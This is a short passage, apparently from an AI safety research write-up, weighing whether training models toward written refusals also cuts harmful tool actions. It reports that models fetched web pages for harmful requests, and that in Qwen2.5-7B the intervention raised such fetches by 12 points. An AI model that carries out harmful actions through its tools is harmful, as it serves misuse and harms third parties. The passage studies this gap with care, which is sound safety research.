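The three models rank in the same order on both measures, as we would expect if training carries over more when written refusals and tool decisions share more of a mechanism. But the rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six, and the researchers chose the strength of the push separately for each model. The order also matches how often the models fetched pages for harmful requests before training, so the models that improved most had the most room to improve. In a fourth model, Qwen2.5-7B, the push raised harmful fetches by 12 points, so a direction for written refusals doesn't always reduce harmful actions.
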